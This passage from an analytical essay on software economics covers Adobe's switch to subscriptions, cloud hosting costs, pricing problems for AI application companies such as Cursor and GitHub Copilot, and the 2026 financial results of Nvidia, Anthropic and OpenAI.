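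Frequent updates are a weaker reason. Adobe could now add a feature in any month instead of saving it for the next release, but it could have done that and still let customers keep the last version they had paid for. JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, does this. After customers protested against its switch to subscriptions in 2015, it promised that anyone who had paid for a year could keep using an older version forever. It still has regular income and releases continuous updates. Adobe's customers lose their programs when they stop paying, which makes more sense if the aim was to stop old copies competing with new ones.

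Stratechery's *Adobe’s Subscription Model & Why Platform Owners Should Care* predicted that subscriptions would significantly reduce piracy. Subscribers' copies periodically check with Adobe that the customer has paid. But people broke this protection within days of the release of the first subscription-only version of Photoshop, and nobody knows how many users of illegal copies would have paid for legal ones.

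The low entry price brought in new customers. Photoshop had cost $699, and it now cost $20 a month. This gave Adobe a reason to offer a subscription, but it doesn't by itself explain why Adobe withdrew the perpetual licence.

Investors also came to prefer subscriptions because they expected them to produce higher and safer profits later. Adobe's shares traded between $31 and $35 in the last quarter of its 2012 financial year and between $46 and $58 a year later, although net income had fallen by 65%. Breakingviews' *Adobe boss strains to make the Harvard grade again* says the shares rose nearly 1,400% between the switch and their peak in November 2021, a period when technology shares in general also rose very strongly. Investors' approval made it easier for Adobe's managers to survive the transition, but it does not explain where the extra profit came from.

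Adobe probably acted for several of these reasons. Besides adding hosting costs, the internet let a seller check each month whether a customer had paid, collect the money by card and switch off a program on the customer's own computer. Renting desktop software to millions of individuals would have been impractical in 1995.

### How much of the price goes on hosting?

Companies count hosting in their cost of revenue, the direct cost of supplying the product. The table's first column of figures also includes costs such as customer support and card fees, so it overstates the cost of hosting. All figures are shares of total revenue.

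| Company and year | Supplying subscriptions, including hosting | Sales and marketing | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, 2013 | 7% | 40% | 20% |
| Adobe, 2025 | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Salesforce, year to January 2025 | 16% | 35% | 14% |
| Dropbox, 2015 | 67% | 32% | 33% |
| Dropbox, 2017 | 33% | 28% | 34% |

In 2013, Adobe spent almost six times as much on sales and marketing as on supplying subscriptions. Most of its subscription revenue that year came from its marketing software. Supplying subscriptions had already cost Adobe 5% of its revenue in 2011, before Creative Cloud existed.

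The share has stayed low. In the six months to May 2026, Adobe spent 8.9% of its subscription revenue on supplying subscriptions, the same as a year earlier, even though its programs now have AI features that use computing power at every request (Adobe, 2026). *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists $2.08 billion of payments promised to suppliers for the 2026 financial year, including payments for outside hosting and data centres. Even if all of that were for hosting, it would be only about 9% of Adobe's 2025 revenue.

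Hosting can still be most of the cost of revenue. In *The Cost of Cloud, a Trillion Dollar Paradox*, Wang and Casado (2021) looked at public software companies that disclose their cloud spending commitments. These commitments averaged 50% of cost of revenue, and one private company told them its actual spending was 81%. At the 50% average, a company whose cost of revenue is $20 out of every $100 it takes in would spend $10 on hosting, and it may well spend $30 on finding customers.

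Dropbox is the exception in the table. It mainly supplies file storage, and in 2017 only 11 million of its more than 500 million registered users paid, so their payments also had to cover the cost of serving the others. In 2015 its cost of revenue was about $6.40 a month per paying user, so a single payment of $60 would have covered less than ten months of costs.

Companies also record these costs differently. Stratechery's *The Dropbox Comp* found that Box, a competitor that sells mainly to businesses, spent 63% of its revenue on sales and marketing in the third quarter of 2017, compared with 26% at Dropbox. But Box counted the hosting of free users as a marketing expense, while Dropbox counted it as cost of revenue.

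### What Dropbox saved by leaving Amazon's cloud

Dropbox at first stored most of its users' files with Amazon. It then built its own storage system in rented data centre space and had moved nearly everything there by the end of 2016. Dropbox reported the results in the prospectus for its 2018 initial public offering.

In 2016 Dropbox's payments to its outside data centre supplier fell by $92.5 million, while the costs of its own equipment and space rose by $53 million, a net saving of $39.5 million. Infrastructure costs fell by another $35.1 million in 2017. That left them about $75 million lower than in 2015, although the number of paying users had grown by more than two thirds.

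Leaving Amazon accounted for only part of this. Dropbox had been storing files twice during the move and stopped when the move ended. It also closed free accounts that nobody had used for a year and whose owners did not answer its emails.

Dropbox's gross margin doubled from 33% to 67% in two years. Much of the increase came from sales growth. If the cost of revenue had stayed at its 2015 level, higher sales alone would have raised the margin to 63%. Without the new system, though, costs would probably have risen with the number of users. By the third quarter of 2024 the margin had reached 82.5%, according to Dropbox (2024). A small part of that further increase came from the company's decision to spread the cost of its servers over five years instead of four.

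### "The Cost of Cloud"

Sarah Wang and Martin Casado, partners at the investment firm a16z, argued that renting computers was greatly reducing software companies' market value. They used Dropbox as their main example and calculated the loss for 50 large public companies.

1. The 50 companies' cloud bills add up to about $8 billion a year.
2. Running the same work on their own machines would cost half as much, saving $4 billion.
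3. Investors were valuing these companies at 24 to 25 times their annual gross profit, so an extra $4 billion of profit would add about $100 billion to their market value.

Extending the calculation to other large companies gave an estimate of more than $500 billion. Of these figures, only the $8 billion is money that cloud companies received. The $4 billion is a possible saving, and the $100 billion depends on share prices in May 2021, which were unusually high. If companies were valued at ten times gross profit, the $4 billion saving would be worth $40 billion.

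The 50% saving is the weakest step in Wang and Casado's argument. They based it on conversations with experts, including the co-founder of a company that sold tools for cutting cloud bills. Wang and Casado put Amazon's operating margin on cloud computing at about 30%, so $70 of every $100 customers pay covers Amazon's costs. To save $50, a customer would have to do the same work for $50, which is $20 less than Amazon spends. That is possible for a company like Dropbox, which has one very large and predictable task and does not need Amazon's sales force or its hundreds of other services. A smaller company with irregular demand would struggle, and would have to take engineers off its own product to try.

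a16z makes money when software companies it has backed go public or find a buyer, as CIO Africa's *The Wrong Way To Think About IT* points out, so higher valuations are good for it. Its investments have included Slack, Okta and Box, according to iStart's *The true cost of long-term cloud*. Wang and Casado say that they are not telling every company to leave the cloud, and they recommend it for start-ups. CIO Africa's reply is that companies should ask which arrangement leaves them most able to invest in growth, since a cheaper one may slow them down.

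### Who gained from the change

Subscriptions were most profitable for sellers that customers already found hard to leave. Designers had trained on Photoshop and exchanged files in its format, so most of them stayed when Adobe switched to subscriptions. The Microsoft division that includes Office and the networking site LinkedIn made an operating profit of $29.7 billion in the year to June 2022, up from $16.2 billion three years earlier. Dropbox competed with Google, Apple and Microsoft, which could bundle storage with other products, and it first reported an annual profit in 2021.

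Cloud companies also gained, because most new software businesses rented computers from them. Amazon's accounts from before the AI boom show how much more profitable renting out computers was than its retail business.

| Year | Cloud share of Amazon's sales | Cloud operating profit | Share of Amazon's total operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10% | $4.3 billion | 105% |
| 2019 | 12% | $9.2 billion | 63% |
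| 2021 | 13% | $18.5 billion | 74% |
| 2022 | 16% | $22.8 billion | 186% |

The share exceeds 100% in years when the rest of Amazon lost money. Subscription software accounts for only some of these profits, since banks, governments and video services also rent Amazon's computers. Amazon also earns money by hosting open-source programs that others wrote. At a margin of 30%, the $8 billion paid by the 50 companies Wang and Casado studied would have given their cloud suppliers a combined operating profit of about $2.4 billion.

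The effect on customers' costs depended on how often they used to upgrade. The table compares the cost of using Photoshop for six years at US prices in 2013, when an upgrade cost $199.

| Six years of Photoshop | New user | Owner of an older version |
|---|---|---|
| Licence, no upgrades | $699 | $0 |
| Licence, upgrade every two years | $1,097 | $597 |
| Subscription at $19.99 a month | $1,439 | $1,439 |
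| Photography plan at $9.99 a month | $719 | $719 |

Adobe introduced the photography plan a few months after the protests began. It made Photoshop cheaper for new users who wanted every update, and someone who needed the program for a single month could get it for much less than $699. People who were content with an old version lost the most, because they could keep it only as long as it worked on their computers. In 2024 the US government sued Adobe, alleging that the company hid the fee it charged many subscribers for cancelling early.

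Dissatisfied customers also created an opening for competitors. In 2015, the British company Serif began selling Affinity Photo, a rival to Photoshop, for a single payment of about $50. The design company Canva bought Serif in 2024 and made the Affinity programs free the next year, except for the AI features, which require a paid subscription.

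## Can companies that build on AI models keep a profit?

Companies that build applications on other companies' AI models have grown very fast, but few have shown that they can keep a profit. Cursor, which sells a program for writing code, had annualized revenue (its latest monthly sales times 12) of $2 billion in February 2026. Two months later, it made a gross profit on sales to businesses but still spent more on serving individual programmers than they paid, according to a TechCrunch report that devtake summarised.

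Adobe can charge every Photoshop subscriber the same fee because a heavy user costs it little more than someone who rarely opens the program. An application company that builds on another company's model usually pays for every token, so heavy users cost it more. The model company may also launch a competing product.

### Why a flat fee is fragile

Suppose a company charges 100 people $20 a month for a coding assistant. Ninety of them use $5 of computing a month each, and the other ten use $200 each. Revenue is $2,000 and computing costs $2,450, so the company loses $450 a month even though it makes $15 on each of the 90 lighter users.

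Adding subscribers does not help. With 1,000 subscribers and the same mix, the company loses $4,500. The mix may also get worse, because a flat fee appeals most to the people who use the product most, and a programmer can now leave several agents working for hours.

The table shows what the company could do about it. Each row changes one thing and ignores all costs except computing.

| Plan | Revenue | Computing cost | Left over |
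|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $20 | $2,000 | $2,450 | −$450 |
| Flat fee of $25, and half the light users leave | $1,375 | $2,225 | −$850 |
| Flat fee of $20, with a limit of $50 of computing each | $2,000 | $950 | $1,050 |
| $20 a month including $20 of computing, with any extra sold at cost | $3,800 | $2,450 | $1,350 |
| Flat fee of $20, with 60% of the computing moved to a model at a tenth of the price | $2,000 | $1,127 | $873 |

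A fee of $24.50 would cover the costs if everybody stayed. But light users get little for their money and are the first to leave, so raising the price can increase the loss.

Even if a limit drove away all ten heavy users, the company would still keep $1,350 a month. But it would lose the customers who value the product most, and a rival with cheaper computing could take them.

Under the metered plan, the company makes nothing on its heavy users, because it sells them extra computing at cost. Its entire $1,350 profit comes from the 90 light users, who each pay for $20 of computing and use $5. If a competitor let them pay only for what they used, that profit would disappear.

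### Cursor's change of price

Until June 2025, Cursor's $20 plan allowed 500 requests a month, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. This pricing worked as long as most requests needed similar amounts of computing. Cursor said that newer models could use more tokens on long tasks, and that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Cursor*).

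On 16 June Cursor stopped counting requests and instead gave each subscriber at least $20 of computing a month at API prices (*Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*). It also introduced a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage. Many customers thought the cheaper plan was now unlimited and ran up charges. In July Cursor apologised and offered full refunds of unexpected charges from the first three weeks (Cursor, 2025).

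Cursor estimated that $20 would cover about 225 requests to Sonnet 4. The old rule had allowed 250, so a customer with average-sized requests lost little. But a customer whose requests were five times as large could now make only about 45.

One customer asked on Cursor's forum what advantage it still had over buying the same models directly and using them in another coding program. Cursor was charging the model companies' own prices and selling extra usage at cost, so customers could easily compare the two options. An application company that prices its product this way has to earn its profit from something other than the tokens.

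### GitHub Copilot's switch to metering

Microsoft owns GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and its coding assistant, Copilot. In April 2026, GitHub announced that all Copilot plans would move to usage-based billing on 1 June (GitHub, 2026). It explained that a short question and a several-hour coding session could cost the customer the same, and that GitHub had been paying much of the difference.

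Subscription prices stayed the same, but each plan now included credits equal to its price, $10 for the cheapest paid plan and $39 for the most expensive. Customers spend the credits on tokens at the model companies' published prices and can buy more when the credits run out. Short code suggestions, which appear as a programmer types, remained unlimited. GitHub stopped letting customers who had used up their allowance continue with a cheaper model.

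A subscriber who uses every credit therefore receives $10 of tokens for $10. GitHub makes money only if some credits go unused or it gets the tokens for less than the published price. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres, so it may well have a discount that an independent start-up could not get. When GitHub added OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in October, it again charged the provider's list price (GitHub, 2026).

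Companies can pool their employees' credits, which saves them money at GitHub's expense. Suppose ten programmers have $19 of credits each. Two use $60 each and eight use $5 each. Without pooling, the two heavy users would exceed their allowances by $82 in total, and the company would pay $272. With pooling, the team's $160 of usage fits within its $190 of credits, so the company pays nothing extra.

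Metering also moves the risk of an unexpectedly large bill from the seller to the customer. *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, on the French site Developpez.com, reports complaints from developers who said they had used up a month's credits in a day. Gartner's *GitHub Ends the Era of Subsidized AI Coding for All Customers* (2026) advised customers to start tracking and controlling their spending immediately. GitHub had also stopped businesses from signing up online while it prepared the change, and did not announce until late August that it would reopen sign-ups (GitHub, 2026).

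### The supplier has lower costs

Model companies face the same problem with their own subscriptions. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly usage limits that it expected to affect fewer than 5% of Claude subscribers. It said one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

But a model company can offer subscribers more usage for the same price than an application company can. If its gross margin on tokens is 60%, as in the earlier example of the $100 payment, tokens with a list price of $500 cost it $200 to supply. It could therefore give a $200 subscriber up to $500 of usage at list prices before losing money, while an application company that pays the list price would lose money after $200.

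That matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding assistants. According to *The Quiet, Galactic Ambitions of Cursor CEO Michael Truell* (2026), Anthropic executives privately told Cursor's leaders that its coding program, Claude Code, was more a research effort than a major commercial push. By February 2026, Claude Code had annualized revenue of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's.

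Cursor had been one of Anthropic's most important customers. *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of Cursor by 鲍 (Bao) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites an employee's estimate that Cursor early on accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. This revenue gave Anthropic a reason to keep supplying Cursor, but also showed Anthropic how much programmers would pay for a product like Cursor.

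A supplier can also stop selling. In 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, a rival of Cursor, when Anthropic cut Windsurf off. The purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the business.

### Sending work to cheaper models

An application company can reduce its dependence on an expensive supplier by choosing a model for each task. Cursor's 2025 plan put no limit on use of its "Auto" setting, in which Cursor, not the customer, picks the model and can send easy requests to a cheap one. One customer complained on Cursor's forum that Auto never used Anthropic's best coding model.

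Caching also saves money. A coding assistant sends much of the same material with every request, including its instructions and the customer's code. Model companies charge far less for text they have already processed, because they can reuse the earlier work. Part of such savings is lost revenue for model companies. Peterson points out that OpenAI's token volume on Vercel's service nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of that usage at published prices grew by only about 15%.

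Cursor went further and built its own models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, told an emergency staff meeting on 5 January 2026 that the company had to do so. It developed a series called Composer from Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi. Bao reports that Cursor says it did more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May. Starting from Kimi saved Cursor from training a model from scratch, but it replaced dependence on Anthropic with some dependence on Chinese developers.

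Cursor still needed a great deal of computing to run and improve its own models. In April, SpaceX, which also owns the AI model Grok, acquired the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion and agreed to pay $10 billion if it did not. Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, reported the completed purchase in August. Cursor said SpaceX's chips would let it build models that were stronger and cheaper to run, according to Sunil (2026), in *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*.

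The price was about 22 times Cursor's annualized revenue of $2.7 billion. Cursor's founders and investors made very large gains, as Instagram's had, before the company had shown that it could earn a steady profit. SpaceX's accounts do not settle whether it can. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue of $7.56 billion for SpaceX's AI business in the third quarter of 2026, with no separate figure for Cursor. That business also rents computing to Anthropic, so SpaceX can earn money even when a programmer leaves Cursor for Claude Code.

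### Charging for results, or for attention

When a company charges by result, its price doesn't depend on the number of tokens used. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its AI agent, Fin, resolves a customer's question. If the agent fails, Intercom still pays for the computing but receives nothing.

Suppose each attempt costs 30 cents. If the agent resolves 60 questions out of 100, the seller takes in $59.40 and spends $30. If it resolves only 30, the seller takes in $29.70 and loses 30 cents. In general, the seller breaks even when the success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by the price of a success.

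Charging per result gives the seller a reason to improve the agent and lets it keep the savings when models get cheaper, at least until a competitor charges less. Buyers know what each resolved question will cost. But buyer and seller have to agree on what counts as a result. Intercom counts a question as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, although some of those customers may have given up. Charging per result also suits tasks with a clear ending better than open-ended work such as designing a program. Salesforce instead began by charging $2 for each conversation with its AI agent, whatever the outcome, and in 2025 added an option to pay 10 cents for each action the agent takes.

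Advertising lets people use a product for free or for less. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that a trial of advertisements in ChatGPT had reached more than $100 million of annualized revenue in under six weeks, though this was only about 0.4% of OpenAI's sales at the time. Amp, a coding agent, introduced a free version with advertisements in October 2025. In the flat-fee example, advertisers would have to pay $4.50 a month per subscriber to cover the loss. Advertising is therefore better suited to short questions from millions of people than to an agent that can use $200 of computing in a month.

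### The 2026 fall in software shares

In January 2026 Anthropic launched Cowork, an assistant that does office tasks using the files on a user's computer. On 30 January it released add-ons for particular professions, including one that reviews contracts. Investors took this as a sign that model companies would compete with business software companies generally. On 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell by about 16%, and shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell by almost 20%.

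American software and services companies lost about $830 billion of market value between 28 January and 4 February, by Reuters' count. Anthropic's product was only one cause. Microsoft lost about $357 billion on 29 January, after its results worried investors about its data-centre spending and cloud growth. Software shares had also been falling since the previous autumn.

Share prices can fall this far without any change in a company's sales, because they depend on profits expected many years ahead. A simple formula values a company at *p* ÷ (*r* − *g*), where *p* is next year's profit, *r* is the annual return investors require and *g* is the annual profit growth they expect. With a profit of $100 and a required return of 10%, a company is worth $2,500 if investors expect growth of 6%. If they lower that expectation to 3%, its value falls by 43% to $1,429.

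Investors had two main fears. One was that customers would build their own software with AI or buy it from a model company. The other was that software companies that charge per user would lose revenue as AI let their customers employ fewer people. A business that pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 support staff will pay $30,000 a month less if it employs 300 fewer, even if it is happy with the software.

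Revenue from around the time of the sell-off shows neither effect. Adobe's revenue rose by 12% to $6.4 billion in the quarter to 27 February 2026. Salesforce's rose by 10% to $41.5 billion in the year to January, partly because it bought the data company Informatica. Salesforce forecast similar growth for the following year.

These figures are weak evidence against the investors' fears. Many business customers sign contracts for a year or more, so the loss of a customer who decided to leave in February might not appear in the accounts until 2027. The figures do show that share prices fell because investors' expectations changed, before any measured loss of business.

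### What an application company can keep to itself

Established software companies hold customer records and know how each customer works. A law firm's software may store its contracts, record who can see each one and send drafts to the right partner for approval. A better model does not replace these functions, and moving them to another supplier is slow and risky. GitHub can also offer Copilot to the many programmers who already keep their code there, without first having to find them.

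New companies start with none of this, but some have still grown quickly. Lovable, whose product builds websites and apps from a written description, increased its annualized revenue from $100 million in July 2025 to over $400 million in March 2026, when it had 146 employees. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) puts its revenue at $2.74 million per employee. That figure does not subtract the cost of models. If Lovable paid 60% of its revenue to model companies, as one estimate suggested for Cursor, it would keep about $1.1 million per employee before paying salaries.

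The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* also found that revenue was surging in the summer of 2026 at Cognition and several other application companies, despite competition from Anthropic and OpenAI. As the title suggests, Cognition was also spending heavily. So there is good evidence that customers want these products, but much less evidence that the companies selling them can cover their costs.

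Application companies can also switch models, which a model company can hardly do in its own products. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI, then the maker of Grok, each had the largest share of OpenRouter's usage at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of that year had only 20% of usage four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. An application company that can use any model does not need to guess which will lead next. Cursor's new owner may limit that freedom, however. By late 2026 the models menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, featured Grok.

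The strongest reason for doubt is that better models can make part of an application unnecessary. Cursor began as an editor for programmers to work on code with an AI model. Over the New Year holiday of 2026, its employees tried Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and found that programmers no longer had to check every line, according to *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026). A programmer who gives an agent a task and gets back a finished feature has less use for an editor. In a promotional interview for Anthropic, Truell said that much of the ability to take on whole tasks "now arrives inside the models themselves".

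Model companies are also trying to learn how individual customers work. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a new company, under its control, to install AI systems for businesses. In October Anthropic committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers to do similar work. This work needs many people and usually earns lower margins than software, so it may increase model companies' revenue without adding much profit. It could still weaken an application company whose main advantage is knowing its customers.

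Application companies are therefore safest when they own something that stays useful after the model improves, such as years of records or a large customer base. A company that mainly offers a better interface to someone else's model is in a weaker position, even if its sales are growing much faster.

### How far the App Store comparison holds

Like Apple, a model company supplies something the application cannot work without, and it can release its own version of a successful product, as Apple has done to many developers. Apple could also remove an app from the iPhone, much as Anthropic cut off Windsurf.

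But Apple controlled the only official way to put an app on an iPhone, whereas application companies can choose among many AI models. During 2025, the number of developers with models on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. These counts overstate the choice for difficult work, because most of the new developers offered open models and the number selling closed ones hardly changed. Customers could switch models, but most spending on coding through Vercel's service still went to Anthropic.

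Apple takes a share of each sale, while a model company charges for usage. If an application drafts a contract for $300 and uses $2 of tokens, the model company receives less than 1% of the price, whereas a 30% commission would be $90. An application that does valuable work with few tokens can therefore keep far more of the price than an iPhone developer selling digital goods.

A usage charge, however, has no upper limit. Apple's commission reduces a developer's margin but can never exceed what the customer paid. The heavy user in the flat-fee example pays $20 and costs the application company $200, so a company that builds on AI models can lose money on the customers who use its product most.

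Model companies may not always charge this way. In January 2026, OpenAI's finance chief proposed that the company could earn a share of the results when its models contribute to scientific discoveries, which would be closer to a commission. OpenAI has also let outside developers offer apps inside ChatGPT since October 2025. If people started finding and using most applications there, OpenAI would stand between developers and their customers, as Apple does on the iPhone.

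## Who is earning the money spent on AI today?

Chip companies are earning most of the profit from AI. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out much more than AI computing, made an operating profit of $45.6 billion in all of 2025. Anthropic made a small operating loss in its latest quarter, and OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar it took in.

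| Company | Quarter ended | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| OpenAI | 30 September 2026 | $10.0 billion | About −$13.5 billion |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Nvidia publishes results every quarter, and Anthropic filed its own with the US stock market regulator before selling shares to the public in November. OpenAI's figures come from journalists who saw documents meant for its investors.

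### Nvidia and its suppliers

Nvidia spent about $25 of every $100 in revenue on making its products and $8 on research, sales and administration, leaving $67 in operating profit. Revenue had doubled in a year, while research, sales and administration costs had risen by 57%. Products for data centres brought in 93% of the revenue.

Few companies as large as Nvidia have ever kept so much of what they charge. Its chips are in short supply, and many AI developers have written their programs around its software. But customers have alternatives. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

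Nvidia's production costs for the quarter, about $29 billion, were revenue for its suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, and SK Hynix of South Korea is a leading supplier of the fast memory they need. Both are very profitable. In 2025, TSMC had a gross margin of about 60%, and SK Hynix made an operating profit of 47 trillion won on revenue of 97 trillion. Both also supply makers of phones and ordinary computers, so only part of their profit came from AI.

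### Cloud companies have high profits and large bills

In their 2025 accounts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google combine AI with older cloud services such as storage and don't report a separate profit for AI. The accounts do show how much the companies spent. In the table, free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
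| Amazon: cloud operating profit | $39.8 billion | $45.6 billion |
| Amazon: spending on buildings and equipment | $77.7 billion | $128.3 billion |
| Amazon: free cash flow | $38.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Alphabet: cloud operating profit | $6.1 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Alphabet: spending on buildings and equipment | $52.5 billion | $91.4 billion |
| Alphabet: free cash flow | $72.8 billion | $73.3 billion |

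Amazon's cloud profit rose while the company as a whole lost most of its free cash flow. This can happen because accountants spread the cost of a machine over its expected life, which is called depreciation. If a cloud company pays $100 upfront for a chip it expects to use for five years, its profit falls by $20 a year, but its cash falls by $100 immediately. Reported profit therefore looks much better than cash flow during a building boom. Amazon's spending also included warehouses and delivery equipment. Alphabet could pay for its data centres from its growing advertising income.

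The expected life is an estimate, and a wrong estimate distorts reported profit for years. If the chip becomes obsolete after three years, its true cost is $33 a year. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing quickly.

Cloud companies have also sold a lot of computing that they have not yet delivered. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, by the markets newsletter writer Sean (2026), reports that at the end of September 2026 customers had committed to buy about $578 billion of services from Amazon's cloud. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion was 19% of that. These commitments become revenue only when the cloud company delivers the computing. Microsoft told investors in October that some capacity it rents from others was running late, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft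 contract that Microsoft has not delivered.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later. Together they give the first detailed account of a leading model company's business. The table's first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per $100 of revenue | Operating profit |
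|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $72 | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $48 | $1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $58 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). It had reserved much of its capacity in advance, so its computing costs did not rise with every new customer, and revenue later exceeded them.

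The improvement stopped in the third quarter. Anthropic needed more computing than it had reserved, and capacity bought at short notice cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts. It also charged less for new models and gave discounts to large customers, which together reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

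Another $2 billion of the quarter's costs came from Anthropic's program to match employees' donations to charity. That charge involved no cash, and without it the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic prefers a measure that also excludes the shares it gives employees as pay, which turns the loss into an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue. Share-based pay is still a cost, because it leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

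It is less clear how much of the computing served customers and how much went to developing new models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of supplying tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of the year, which would mean a gross margin of about 85%. But it also puts computing for research at $9.7 billion, more than the roughly $9 billion Anthropic spent on all computing in that period, so at least one of the figures must cover something else. Total spending on computing is the safer figure to use anyway, because a model company that stopped developing new models would soon lose customers.

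Anthropic's cash position was better than its operating results. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, and it spent only $482 million on its own buildings and equipment (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Its suppliers had paid for most of the machines it used.

### Why Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, observes that Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. It was five times the company's revenue, but the operating loss was only $693 million. An accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, made up $72.4 billion of the net loss.

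Suppose an investor lends a start-up $100 million and can exchange the loan for a million shares. When the shares are worth $100 each, the investor's claim is worth $100 million. If the shares rise to $300, the claim is worth $300 million, and the start-up has to record the extra $200 million as a loss, even though it hasn't paid out any money. The other shareholders do lose value, because the investor gets shares for a third of their current price.

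Anthropic's reported loss was so large because investors had decided the company was worth much more. In the third quarter, too, changes in the value of notes and similar agreements made up $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the notes had in effect already become shares. Over the first nine months, these changes made up $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

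### Sales through the cloud companies

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A business with an account at one of them can add Claude to its existing bill, and the cloud company keeps a share of the price.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029*, citing The Information, put the commissions that cloud companies charge Anthropic on marketplace sales at only about $1.3 million in 2024. They must now be far larger. If half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came through marketplaces, each ten percentage points of commission would have cost it about $850 million. Anthropic also pays the cloud companies for computing.

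When customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through Microsoft's cloud, because it treats Microsoft as the seller. OpenAI's share is about 20 cents of each dollar, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

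Both methods are legal, but they make revenue and margins hard to compare. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $30, and the model company spends $50 on computing. The model company makes $20 under either method, but its margin is 20% if it counts the full $100 as revenue and 29% if it counts only its $70 share.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026 to $10 billion, helped by new models and sharp price cuts. Its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The loss fell as a share of revenue, from 150% to 109%.

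OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. Including it gives a loss of about $13.5 billion. The amount of cash OpenAI used differs from this loss because some costs involve no cash payment and some payments do not yet count as costs.

The two companies' adjusted margins, 15% for Anthropic and −109% for OpenAI, are too far apart for accounting methods to explain. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $20.9 billion, against about $14.5 billion at Anthropic. One likely reason is ChatGPT's very large number of free users, who use computing power but bring in little money. Almost 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage.

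### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

News reports on Anthropic's prospectus gave very different totals for its future spending on computing, mostly because the writers included different things, and partly because Anthropic signed more contracts while preparing to sell shares.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($45 billion) |
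| $441 billion | The 70% of seven contracts, worth $630 billion in all, that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| $475 billion | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers, including SpaceX |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Deals worth $417 billion, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus leases of chips |
| $901 billion | All purchase and lease commitments as of 10 November, including leases that have not started |

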